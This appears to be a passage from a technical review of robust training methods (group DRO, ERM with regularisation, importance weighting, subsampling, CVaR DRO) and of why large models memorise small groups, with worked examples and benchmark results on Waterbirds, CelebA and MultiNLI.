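A made-up example shows why the penalty affects the two methods differently. Suppose the network could reduce its loss on waterbirds on land from 1.0 to 0.2, but only with larger parameters that add 0.05 to the penalty. The group is 1.2% of the data, so the change lowers ERM's average loss by about 0.01. This is less than the added penalty, so ERM leaves the group badly fitted. If this is the worst group and the others stay below 0.2, the change lowers the loss that group DRO minimises by 0.8, which is more than the added penalty, so group DRO fits the group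 better.

Sagawa and colleagues describe ERM as giving up worst-group accuracy in return for average accuracy. This matches CelebA, where ERM has the higher average accuracy in training (95.7% compared with 95.0%) and on the test set (95.8% compared with 93.5%). But on Waterbirds, group DRO has the higher average accuracy, both in training (99.1% compared with 97.6%) and on the test set (96.6% compared with 95.7%). Neglecting the small group there probably let ERM keep its parameters smaller, as in the made-up example. So a strong penalty can make ERM worse even on average accuracy.

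It is less clear that strong regularisation harms ERM on CelebA. ERM's worst-group accuracy fell from 41.1% to 37.8%, but the test group is so small that a 3.3-point difference could easily be chance. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 41.1% to 86.7%, which is too large a change to be chance.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, also changed, because stable training with a strong penalty required a lower one. With the strong penalty, Sagawa and colleagues used 0.00001 on both datasets, compared with 0.001 on Waterbirds and 0.0001 on CelebA under standard training. In gradient descent, the penalty shrinks the parameters at each step in proportion to the learning rate times λ. This product rose by a factor of 100 on both datasets, although λ itself rose by a factor of 10,000 on Waterbirds and 1,000 on CelebA. Smaller steps also slow the fitting of the training data,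 so they may account for part of the difference between standard and strong regularisation. This does not affect the comparison of ERM with group DRO under the strong penalty, since both used the same settings.

### Stopping early

Sagawa and colleagues applied early stopping by training ResNet-50 for one epoch and BERT for three. Group DRO's worst-group test accuracy was then 86.0% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI. Its average test accuracy was 0.6 to 2.8 points lower than ERM's.

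The gap between worst-group training and test accuracy shrinks most clearly on MultiNLI. With 20 epochs, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 99.0% in training and 66.4% on the test set, a gap of 32.6 points. With three epochs, the model fitted the training data less well but did better on the test set, and the gap was 5.6 points. ERM's gap also shrank, from 34.2 to 12.6 points, but almost entirely because its training accuracy fell. Its test accuracy barely changed (65.7% and 66.0%).

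The one-epoch image results are weaker evidence about the gap, because several models are more accurate on the test set than in training. For example, group DRO on Waterbirds has an accuracy of 74.2% in training and 86.0% on the test set. The training figure is probably an average over the epoch, including early batches that the network saw before it had learned much.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) checked this independently in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. They trained group DRO models and compared the final network with the one from the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy. One of their datasets was FMOW, a collection of satellite images grouped by region of the world, where the task is to recognise how land or buildings are used.

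| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO, final epoch | Group DRO, best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9 | 68.5 | 90.7 |
| CelebA | 44.0 | 66.3 | 90.6 |
| MultiNLI | 67.5 | 70.1 | 73.5 |
| CivilComments | 61.0 | 70.6 | 80.4 |
| FMOW | 31.4 | 30.2 | 33.1 |

The best epoch beats the final one on every dataset, by more than 20 points on Waterbirds and CelebA. On MultiNLI and FMOW the gain is about three points, and Izmailov and colleagues report no variation between runs for group DRO on these two datasets. Their MultiNLI runs lasted 10 epochs instead of 20, which may partly explain why stopping early helped less than it did for Sagawa and colleagues.

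*What You See is What You Get* (2022) similarly reports that, for ℓ2 penalties, early stopping and training methods designed to protect privacy, the difference between training and test accuracy on the worst group grew as the regularisation became weaker. With ℓ2 penalties, the difference could appear very early in training, and test accuracy fluctuated widely from epoch to epoch. A fixed rule such as "stop after five epochs" is therefore risky. Choosing the epoch on a validation set works well only if the set contains enough examples of the small groups. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found this requirement to be a serious obstacle when data are scarce.

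### Adjusting for group size

Strong regularisation does not shrink the gap between training and test accuracy equally in every group. In the Waterbirds group DRO model with λ = 1.0, a penalty 10,000 times the default, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group, waterbirds on land, and 1.0 point for the largest. The smallest group's test accuracy was 84.6%, so the network must have classified all 56 of its training examples correctly. That training accuracy gives group DRO no sign that the group needs more weight.

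Sagawa and colleagues dealt with this by adding an estimate of the gap to each group's training loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\left\{\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell_i(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}$$

Here n_g is the size of group g, and C is a constant that the researcher tunes. The square root comes from theoretical bounds on the generalisation gap, which generally shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the sample size n grows. The term is a rule of thumb, since it depends only on the group's size, not on how varied or difficult the group is.

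On Waterbirds, C = 2 gave the best worst-group validation accuracy. The added terms are then as follows.

| Group | Training images | 2/√n_g |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.034 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.062 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 0.147 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 0.267 |

Suppose the training loss on landbirds on land is 0.25, which makes their adjusted loss 0.284. Waterbirds on land then count as the harder group until their training loss falls below 0.017. Without the adjustment, the threshold would be 0.25. The adjustment therefore makes group DRO keep lowering the small group's training loss, to leave room for the larger rise in loss that is likely on new images.

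Adding the same terms to ERM would change nothing. The average loss would become

$$\sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\frac{n_g}{n}\left(L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right)=\sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\frac{n_g}{n}L_g(\theta)+\text{constant}$$

where L_g(θ) is the average training loss of group g. The constant does not depend on θ, so the same θ minimises both sides. In group DRO the terms don't depend on θ either, but they can change which group has the highest total, and so which group's loss the training reduces.

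With strong ℓ2 penalties, the adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, cutting worst-group error by more than a third. Average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 86.7% to 87.8%, which is well within the noise, and average accuracy barely changed, from 93.5% to 93.4%. One would expect a small effect on CelebA because its smallest group has 1,387 training images, so with C = 2 the added terms for the smallest and largest groups would differ by only 0.046, compared with 0.233 on Waterbirds.

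A larger C is not always better. With C = 4 on Waterbirds, the model did even better on the small groups but worse on the large ones, such as landbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues found that the adjustment also helped when they stopped training early. They left a careful study of that combination to later work because the group losses have not settled when training stops early.

### Cases that fit the argument badly

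On Waterbirds, group DRO beat ERM by 16.9 points under standard training, although both models fitted every training image. Sagawa and colleagues nevertheless describe the two methods as performing similarly in this setting. If the lead is real, most of group DRO's advantage on this dataset did not need strong regularisation, which added a further 7.7 points. One explanation for the lead is that group DRO gave the small groups more weight early in training, before the losses vanished, and so reached a different network among the many that fit the data.

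The lead is too large to come from the random selection of test images, but it may depend on the settings or on the training run. Izmailov and colleagues found no lead on Waterbirds at the final epoch (68.5% for group DRO and 68.9% for ERM), with a standard deviation of 6.0 points between group DRO runs. They found one on CelebA, where Sagawa and colleagues had found a tie, but they had tuned the penalty and learning rate for group DRO and not for ERM, so stronger regularisation may have produced that lead. Without strong regularisation, a perfect fit removes the reason to expect group DRO to do better than ERM, but it does not guarantee that their results will be the same.

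An ℓ2 penalty did not help BERT on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues tried seven strengths, from 0.01 to 10, and the worst-group accuracy was always similar to or worse than with no penalty. Izmailov and colleagues saw the same for ERM with *weight decay*, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step and has much the same effect as an ℓ2 penalty. With no decay, the worst-group accuracy was 66.1% and the average 82.3%. With a decay of 1 they were 63.2% and 81.4%, and with a decay of 3 they were 43.0% and 74.5%, so decay strong enough to have a large effect lowered average accuracy too. Early stopping did help group DRO on MultiNLI, so the argument holds there only if "regularisation" means whatever prevents a perfect fit without damaging the model in other ways. The ℓ2 penalty is one option among several, and a user has to test which of them works.

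For BERT, the usual short training run already provides the regularisation that group DRO needs on this dataset. BERT's developers suggested three epochs, and Sagawa and colleagues note that researchers usually train such models on a new task for only a few epochs, so the 20-epoch run that failed was the unusual one. Researchers commonly train image networks to convergence, so for those networks the advice does require a change in practice. Penalties may also work better on other language models than on BERT. *STaR-DRO* (2026), which describes a later variant of group DRO, recommends a weight decay between 0.05 and 0.15 for its own setting, often with higher values when the groups are numerous or small.

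Even for one model and one dataset, more regularisation can help or hurt depending on the learning rate. *Rank2Replace* (2026), a paper on a different robust method, includes group DRO as a baseline. When the weight decay rose from 0 to 0.1, group DRO's worst-group accuracy increased from 53.39% to 58.21% at a learning rate of 0.0001, but fell from 58.29% to 49.25% at a learning rate of 0.001. At the higher rate, the same decay shrinks the parameters ten times as much per step, which may be why accuracy fell. A recommended weight decay is therefore of little use without the corresponding learning rate.

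The claim that regularised ERM neglects the worst group also has a counterexample. Idrissi and colleagues tuned each method's learning rate, weight decay, batch size and stopping epoch for worst-group validation accuracy, trying 50 random combinations with five runs each.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.5 | 87.1 |
| CelebA | 79.7 | 86.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.6 | 78.0 |

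On Waterbirds the difference is smaller than the 3.4-point standard deviation of group DRO's own runs. Sagawa and colleagues had also tuned ERM for the worst group, but reached only 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA. They tried three penalties per dataset and fixed the learning rate for each, so the wider search probably explains much of the improvement. Izmailov and colleagues also found that moderate weight decay raised ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA by about five points compared with none. The 21.3% on Waterbirds is therefore ERM's result under a penalty that suits group DRO, and a well-tuned ERM model can do better. On CelebA and MultiNLI, group DRO is still clearly ahead of tuned ERM.

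It is also uncertain what long training damages. Izmailov and colleagues took the finished group DRO networks and retrained only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into an answer, on validation examples with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 68.5% to 88.2% for the final-epoch Waterbirds networks and from 66.3% to 90.4% for the CelebA networks. Networks from the best epoch reached 89.9% and 91.1% after the same retraining. Most of the information needed to classify the small groups was therefore still present after long training, but the last layer used it poorly. This agrees with the finding that an unregularised network generalises badly to small groups, but regularising the whole network is not the only way to correct the problem.

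## Why large models memorise small groups

Large networks often classify rare training examples correctly by using details that don't carry over to new examples. Researchers informally call this *memorising*. An explanation has to cover why it happens to small groups in particular, and why giving those groups more weight doesn't prevent it.

### Wider networks, worse small groups

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) followed up the group DRO experiments by changing the model's size instead of its regularisation. They weighted every group by the inverse of its frequency.

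One experiment on CelebA used ResNet10, a small image network, at widths from 1 to 96. The narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of the worst group in the training set and 25.6% in the test set. As the width grew, the training errors disappeared and the average test error fell, but the worst-group test error rose to over 60%.

The Waterbirds experiment used a simpler model. A fixed network turned each photograph into a list of numbers, a random matrix turned that list into up to 10,000 new features, and logistic regression classified the bird from those features. The lowest worst-group test error was 26.6%, from a model with 90 features and a worst-group training error of 17.7%. Among models large enough to fit all the training data, the lowest worst-group test error was 42.4%.

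Without weighting, the worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds, regardless of model size. Small models therefore gained a lot from weighting, while large models did about as badly as without it. The large models classified all their training examples correctly, but their test error was highest on blond men and waterbirds on land, the smallest group in each dataset.

### Data built to show the effect

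Photographs differ in too many ways to show which property of the data is responsible, so Sagawa and colleagues generated 3,000 artificial examples. Each example has a label y and a spurious attribute a, which can each be 1 or −1 and which agree in 90% of the examples. The input consists of 100 *core features*, each equal to y plus noise with a variance of 100, and 100 *spurious features*, each equal to a plus noise with a variance of 1.

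A single core feature barely predicts the label, but averaging all 100 reduces the noise variance to 1, so the sign of the average matches the label 84.1% of the time. The average of the spurious features has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so its sign almost always matches the spurious attribute *a*.

The artificial data reproduced the pattern in the photographs. A small model had the lowest worst-group test error, 28.5%, while large models levelled off at around 55%. When the researchers removed the information about a from the spurious features, leaving only noise, large models did better than small ones on the worst group. Size was therefore harmful only because the large models used the spurious features.

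Larger models did worse on the worst group only when two properties of the data were both high enough. The first is the *majority fraction*, the share of examples in which a and y agree. The second is the *spurious-core information ratio*, the noise variance of the core features divided by that of the spurious features. This ratio is 100 in the standard setting. With a majority fraction of 0.5, large models beat all the small ones.

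### Fewer examples to memorise

Sagawa and colleagues explain this by hypothesising that, of the many classifiers that fit the training data perfectly, training favours those that require less memorising. A classifier based on the spurious features has to memorise the examples in which a and y disagree, while one based on the core features has to memorise those whose core features point to the wrong label.

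The noise levels in the artificial data are known, so one can count the examples that each averaging rule would get wrong among 3,000:

| Majority fraction | Information ratio | Wrong with core features | Wrong with spurious features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 476 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 476 | 1,500 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 476 | 681 |

The spurious features leave fewer examples to memorise in the standard setting, but the core features leave fewer in the other two rows. The count is rough because a model can combine both kinds of features. By this count, the switch between the two happens at an information ratio of about 2, whereas in the experiments large models could already do worse at ratios from about 1.

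To make the idea exact, the researchers analysed a linear model with one core feature, one spurious feature and a large number N of pure noise features. When N is large, the noise vectors of any two examples are almost at right angles. If each noise vector has squared length s², the model can memorise an example by adding c/s² times that example's noise vector to its parameters. This changes the output on that example by c, barely changes the output on any other, and adds about c²/s² to the squared length of the parameter vector. Memorising k examples adds about k times as much.

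The length matters because, when a linear model can separate the classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss (the usual loss for two-class problems) moves the parameter vector towards the direction of the shortest vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. The *margin* is the label times the model's output. A solution with less memorising is shorter. Sagawa and colleagues proved that the squared length needed grows with the number of minority examples if the model uses the spurious feature, and with the size of the whole dataset if it doesn't.

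"An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations" proves that worst-group error is at least 2/3 with high probability, which is worse than random guessing, under certain conditions. There must be at least 100 minority examples, at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority example, a very precise spurious feature and enough noise features. With no noise features, a perfectly precise spurious feature and unlimited data, weighted training keeps worst-group error below 1/4.

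Waterbirds has about 19 majority images per minority image, so the theorem shows that the mechanism can occur, but not that it is the cause in photographs. The researchers also note that their model assumes the core feature is noisier than the spurious one. Bird shapes may instead be perfectly reliable but harder to learn than backgrounds.

### A theory without groups

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied the second possibility, in which the spurious feature is simple. Their model learns to predict a number through ordinary, unweighted training, and the data have no groups. To measure how much the model uses the background, they combine the background of one image with an unrelated object and compute the covariance between the model's output for the combined image and the first image's label. If the model ignores backgrounds, the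 covariance is zero.

Linear regression with more examples than parameters and no penalty has a covariance of zero on average. A ridge penalty, which is the ℓ2 penalty under its name in regression, makes it positive. A small case shows why. Suppose the label equals the core feature, both features have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. With unlimited data the solutions are:

| Penalty λ | Weight on core | Weight on spurious | Covariance |
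|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.225 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.373 | 0.282 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.07 |

Two medium-sized weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight, so the penalty moves some of the weight to the correlated feature. A very strong penalty shrinks all outputs, so the covariance falls again. Bombari and Mondelli proved that, given enough examples, the penalty that minimises ordinary test loss lies in the range where the covariance is still rising. This fits the Waterbirds result that a strong penalty lowered ERM's accuracy on the worst group.

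They then showed that a very large random-features model gives almost the same predictions as linear regression with a positive penalty, even if its own penalty is zero. Removing the explicit penalty therefore does not remove the dependence on the background. The size of the hidden penalty depends on the nonlinear function in the features. In their experiment, it was about 0.05 for tanh, a standard choice, and about 0.005 for a nearly linear function. With the nearly linear function, the covariance was close to zero, although the model was just as large.

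The theory supports the mechanism behind the memorisation account but qualifies the idea of counting examples. In the proof, the nonlinear part of the features adds a term that connects each training example only with itself. Like the noise features above, this term can absorb an example's remaining error without affecting the others. But the penalty depends on the squared size of those errors, so a large model can memorise a little of every example instead of all of a few. The dependence on the background also grows when the background varies mostly along a few directions, which is how the theory represents simplicity. The theory does not cover weighted training, the setting Sagawa and colleagues used.

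### The effect of weights wears off

Weighting the minority more heavily fails to stop deep networks from memorising it, even if they memorise it because it is small. Byrd and Lipton gave the first clear evidence of this failure in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 training images of each, and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, most of the weightings gave about the same result as no weighting.

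The 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of 82% of the test images on average, while models with the same weights but different random starting points agreed on 78%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first uses majority votes over nine runs, which removes some randomness. Still, they are not evidence that the weights mattered more than the starting point. The effect of the weights can take a long time to disappear. With the most extreme weights, BERT needed over 100 epochs to settle on a sentence-comparison task, instead of the usual three or four.

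Theorists had already warned of this, as Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) point out in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* For example, Wen, Yu and Greiner observed in 2014 that, for convex losses, a model with zero loss on every example is optimal under any weighting. Their observation does not determine which of the many such models training reaches.

### A proof for linear models

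Zhai and colleagues answered this for a linear model with output θ·x and squared loss. Let q_i be the weight of example i, which may change at every step, as in group DRO. A gradient step with learning rate η is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\,(\theta_t\cdot x_i-y_i)\,x_i$$

The proof has three steps:

1. Everything in the brackets is a single number, so each step adds a multiple of each input vector x_i to the parameters. The weights affect the multiples and nothing else. The total change since the start, θ_t − θ_0, is therefore always a combination of the training inputs, which means that it lies in their *span*.
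2. Suppose two solutions fit every label exactly and both differ from θ_0 by a vector in the span. Their difference v is also in the span, so v = c₁x₁ + … + c_nx_n for some numbers c_i. Both solutions give the same outputs on the training data, so v·x_i = 0 for every i. Then v·v = c₁(v·x₁) + … + c_n(v·x_n) = 0, so v is zero and the solutions are identical.
3. Within the span, the outputs on the training inputs determine the parameters. If the training loss goes to zero, the outputs approach the labels, so the parameters approach the single solution from step 2.

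For the inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), with labels 1 and −1, many parameter vectors fit both labels, including (0, −2, 1) and (2, 0, −1). But training that starts from zero can only reach vectors of the form a(1, 0, 1) + b(0, 1, 1) = (a, b, a + b). Fitting the labels requires 2a + b = 1 and a + 2b = −1, so a = 1 and b = −1, and the only reachable solution is (1, −1, 0). The next table shows the parameters during training with η = 0.1.

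| Steps | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.050, −0.050, 0.000) | (0.090, −0.010, 0.080) |
| 10 | (0.401, −0.401, 0.000) | (0.461, −0.117, 0.344) |
| 100 | (0.994, −0.994, 0.000) | (0.871, −0.763, 0.108) |
| 1,000 | (1.000, −1.000, 0.000) | (1.000, −1.000, 0.000) |

After ten steps, the output on the second example is 0.227 with unequal weights, which has the wrong sign, and −0.401 with equal weights. After 1,000 steps, the weights make no visible difference.

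The argument assumes that the training loss reaches zero. Zhai and colleagues proved that it does if no input is a linear combination of the others, the learning rate is small enough and every example's weight settles at a positive value. They also trained a linear model on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all ended at the same parameters.

### From squared loss to classification

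Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss or its multi-class version, cross-entropy. These losses never reach zero, so when a linear model separates the classes, its parameters keep growing and only their direction converges. That direction is again the same for all positive importance weights. It is the *maximum-margin* direction, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a parameter vector of fixed length. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) analysed this case for fixed weights, and Zhai and colleagues extended the linear result to weights that change during training.

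The reason is the shape of the loss. For a large margin m, the logistic loss is close to e^(−m), and multiplying it by a weight w gives

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)}$$

A weight of 20 therefore has the same effect as lowering the example's margin by ln 20, or about 3. This is a big change when margins are around 2, but it hardly matters once they have grown to 200.

### Very wide networks

Zhai and colleagues extended the squared-loss result to neural networks by making them so wide that they behave almost like linear models throughout training. The prediction gap between weighted training and ERM on any new input of length at most 1 then shrinks at least as fast as the width to the power −1/4. By this bound, halving the gap takes a network 16 times as wide. The result holds with high probability under these conditions:

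- The network is fully connected, and its activation function and the function's derivative are smooth enough to rule out sudden jumps.
- The last layer's weights start at zero, and both methods start from the same network.
- The gradients of the network's output at the start of training, one for each training input, are linearly independent, and a related matrix stays invertible as the width grows.
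- The learning rate is small, every example's weight settles at a positive value, and training continues indefinitely.

ResNet-50 and BERT do not meet these conditions. Very wide networks of this kind barely change their internal features during training, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that results about them may not transfer to ordinary networks. They have no such theorem for the logistic loss without a penalty, because the parameters keep growing and the linear approximation eventually fails.

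### Why discarding examples is different

The linear results require positive weights, and discarding an example gives it a weight of zero. In the worked case, training on the first example alone leads to (0.5, 0, 0.5) instead of (1, −1, 0). Subsampling can therefore change the solution a large model reaches, even after unlimited training.

The memorisation account also predicts the direction of the change. If the artificial dataset keeps 150 examples from each of its four groups, a model using the core features misclassifies about 95 of the 600 examples and a model using the spurious features misclassifies 300, so using the core features now leaves fewer examples to memorise. Upweighting does not have this effect, because giving an example a weight of 20 is like including 20 copies of it with the same noise vector, and memorising one copy memorises them all.

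Sagawa and colleagues found that with subsampling, larger models had lower worst-group and average error. On CelebA, a large model trained on 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small model, trained on all the data with reweighting, had errors of 25.6% and 11.3%, respectively. Idrissi and colleagues also found that over long training runs, performance declined less with subsampling than with reweighting.

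*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) describes another possible reason, which involves no spurious feature. Suppose two classes have p and m examples, with p much larger than m. If the data are Gaussian, the larger class contains more extreme points, and these push the boundary towards the smaller class. The bias of the ERM classifier is close to

$$\sqrt{2\log(p/\delta)}-\sqrt{2\log(m/\delta)}$$

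where δ is a small number that sets the probability of the result failing. Subsampling makes the classes equal in size and brings the bias close to zero. If the data are uniform, they have no long tails, and both methods have almost no bias. Whether discarding data helps thus depends on the shape of the data as well as the group sizes.

### Keeping the weights effective

The proofs describe training that continues until the loss goes to zero, so their conclusion does not apply if training stops earlier or the penalty is strong enough. Zhai and colleagues also quantified their result on weak penalties. For wide networks with squared loss, if the training loss of a penalised, weighted model falls below ε, its predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most the order of √ε. In a later thesis, *Contextures*, Zhai (2025) concludes more broadly that reweighting usually does not work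 as expected. This is too pessimistic for small models or early stopping, where weighting has worked well on some of these datasets.

Wang and colleagues kept the perfect fit and changed the loss. Their *polynomially-tailed loss* behaves like 1/m^α for large margins, where α is a positive constant. Multiplying it by a weight gives

$$\frac{w}{m^{\alpha}}=\frac{1}{\left(m/w^{1/\alpha}\right)^{\alpha}}$$

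so the weight divides the margin by a constant factor instead of subtracting a constant amount. The factor matters just as much when the margins are large. For linear models, they proved that the final direction now depends on the weights. In one setting with two unequal classes and α = 1, they also proved that the test error goes to zero if the minority's weight is about the cube of the imbalance ratio. With ten times as many majority examples, this means a weight of about 1,000 instead of the usual 10. When the imbalance is severe enough, the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 in this setting.

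They tested the loss on 2% of the CelebA training data, in which the smallest group had 33 images. They trained every network until it fitted the data, without early stopping or strong regularisation, and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, no weights | 43.1 | 2.9 |
| Cross-entropy, weighted | 43.1 | 2.9 |
| Polynomial loss, weighted | 53.3 | 1.5 |
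| Cross-entropy, group DRO | 60.4 | 2.4 |
| Polynomial loss, group DRO | 66.5 | 1.9 |
| Cross-entropy, subsampling | 72.1 | 8.6 |

The first two rows are identical, including the standard errors, which may be a copying mistake, although the theory does predict similar values. The new loss improved on weighted cross-entropy by about ten points. Subsampling has the highest average, but its results varied so much between runs that its lead over group DRO with the polynomial loss could be chance.

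The result for group DRO with cross-entropy fits the theory least well. Group DRO beat unweighted training by 17 points, similar to its lead on Waterbirds under standard training, even though both methods fitted all the training data. The proofs describe what happens as training continues indefinitely, so they don't rule this out. ResNet-50 can also change its features during training, and group DRO's weights may influence which features it learns.

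## Training without group labels: CVaR DRO and Just Train Twice

Group DRO, upweighting and subsampling all need a group label for every training example. To supply these labels for CivilComments, annotators would have to mark every identity mentioned in every training comment. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, add that developers of speech recognisers and translation systems often don't ask users for sensitive information, and may not know in advance which groups need protection.

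Methods that train without group labels usually use the loss instead. When a model performs poorly on a group, many of that group's examples have high losses. CVaR DRO and JTT therefore both give more weight to high-loss examples, which doesn't require knowing which group each example belongs to.

### The worst fraction of the examples

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average loss of the fraction α of examples with the highest losses. CVaR DRO trains a model to minimise it:

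$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\,\ell_i(\theta)\quad\text{where}\quad 0\le q_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha n},\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i=1$$

Here q_i is the weight of example i. The upper limit spreads the weight over at least αn examples; without it, all the weight would go to the example with the highest loss. If αn is a whole number, the αn examples with the highest losses get a weight of 1/(αn) each, and the rest get none. With α = 1, every example has the same weight and the objective is the same as in ERM.

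CVaR is an upper bound on the average loss of any group that makes up at least the fraction α of the data. The average loss of a group with n_g examples is the weighted sum above with a weight of 1/n_g on each member and zero on every other example. If n_g is at least αn, then 1/n_g is at most 1/(αn), so these weights are within the limit. CVaR is the maximum over all allowed weights, so it is at least the group's average loss. This argument depends only on the group's size, so the bound holds for every large enough group, including groups that nobody has thought of.

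The bound is weaker for a smaller group. If losses are never negative and the group makes up a share s of the data, its average loss is at most α/s times the CVaR. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training data, so with α = 0.2 their average loss could be up to about 17 times the CVaR.

An equivalent formula makes CVaR easier to compute:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta)=\min_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(\ell_i(\theta)-\eta,\,0\big)\right\}$$

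The best threshold η is the loss that separates the worst fraction α of examples from the rest, so examples with losses below η do not contribute to the objective. In practice, training selects the highest losses within each small batch. In *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) proved that, for convex losses, the number of gradient computations their algorithms need does not depend on the size of the training set. In their experiments, the algorithms were 9 to 36 times as efficient as methods that use all the data at each step.

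### Ten examples, one of them mislabelled

Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on each of eight ordinary examples, 2.0 on a correctly labelled minority example, and 3.0 on a mislabelled ordinary example.

| α | Weight on mislabelled example | Weight on minority example | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.58 |

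Setting α = 0.1 to match the minority example's share of the data puts all the weight on the mislabelled example. Training then lowers the objective by teaching the model a wrong answer, and the loss on the minority example could fall to zero or rise to 2.9 without changing the objective. The bound still holds, since 2.0 is less than 3.0, but it does not help the minority. Raising α to 0.2 includes the minority example, but then gives no direct guarantee for groups smaller than a fifth of the data.

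Group DRO handles this case better because it uses group labels. The mislabelled example belongs to the majority group, whose nine examples have an average loss of 0.42. The minority group's average loss is 2.0, so group DRO puts all the weight on the minority.

### Fairness without demographics

Hashimoto and colleagues used a related objective to protect unknown groups of users in systems that developers retrain on user data. A group that gets worse results may stop using the system, which leaves less data on that group for retraining, and the retrained system then serves it even worse.

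One of their examples shows how this can start with two equal groups. Half the users are at position −1 and half at 1, and each user's loss is the squared distance between their position and the model's output θ. At θ = 0, everyone has a loss of 1. A user with loss r stays with probability e^(−r), and equal numbers of new users join both groups in each round. If one group happens to have 55% of the users, ERM moves θ towards that group. Its loss falls to 0.81 and the other group's rises to 1.21, so 44% of the larger group stay but only 30% of the smaller. In the next round, the larger group has about 55.5% of the users, and the imbalance keeps growing.

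Hashimoto and colleagues' remedy was to minimize the worst-case loss over a ball of distributions around the training data, measured by the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. Like CVaR, this objective ignores examples whose loss is below a threshold, but it squares the amount by which the other losses exceed the threshold, so the highest losses matter even more. They proved that with a radius of (1/α − 1)², the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the loss of every group that makes up at least a share α of the data, for the small α of interest here.

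This radius is larger than necessary. A group with a 10% share has a divergence of at most 9 from the whole population, but the formula gives a radius of 81. A ball of that radius contains every subset with at least 1.2% of the data, so the objective covers far smaller groups than intended. In the ten-example case with α = 0.2, the radius is 16, which still allows all the weight to go to the mislabelled example. The worst-case loss is then 3.0, compared with 2.5 for CVaR.

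The usefulness of such a bound depends on how the losses vary. If all members of a group have the same loss and the groups differ widely, the highest losses all come from the worst group, and the bound is tight. If a few members of a group have very high losses, the objective concentrates on them even when the group's average loss is already low.

In a simulation with two groups of users, ERM's accuracy on the group that became the minority dropped rapidly after about 300 rounds of retraining in most runs. The robust method stayed at about 80% accuracy. Hashimoto and colleagues also built simple autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets and asked 1,000 crowd workers to retype tweets with their help. Some tweets were in African-American English and others in Standard American English. The researchers used the workers' answers to simulate how the number of users would change. For African-American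 English, the robust systems raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of users who would stay from 0.70 to 0.85. The scores for Standard American English fell slightly.

This is encouraging evidence from real people, but the long-run effects come from a simulation, and the workers retyped assigned tweets instead of writing their own. Hashimoto and colleagues advised against using the method for high-stakes decisions such as loans, because the groups that the objective protects may not match the groups that have suffered discrimination. They also left open whether any method could protect unknown groups while resisting outliers, since both show up as high losses.

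### When the objective returns the ERM classifier

Outliers are not the only problem with these objectives. The proof by Hu and colleagues that divergence balls rank classifiers by their ordinary error rate has a simple counterpart for CVaR. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, showed that if the loss is the 0-1 loss and the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, then

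$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{\text{error rate}}{\alpha}\right\}$$

The worst fraction α includes misclassified examples before correctly classified ones. If there are at least αn errors, the value is 1. Otherwise, it is the number of errors divided by αn, regardless of which examples are misclassified.

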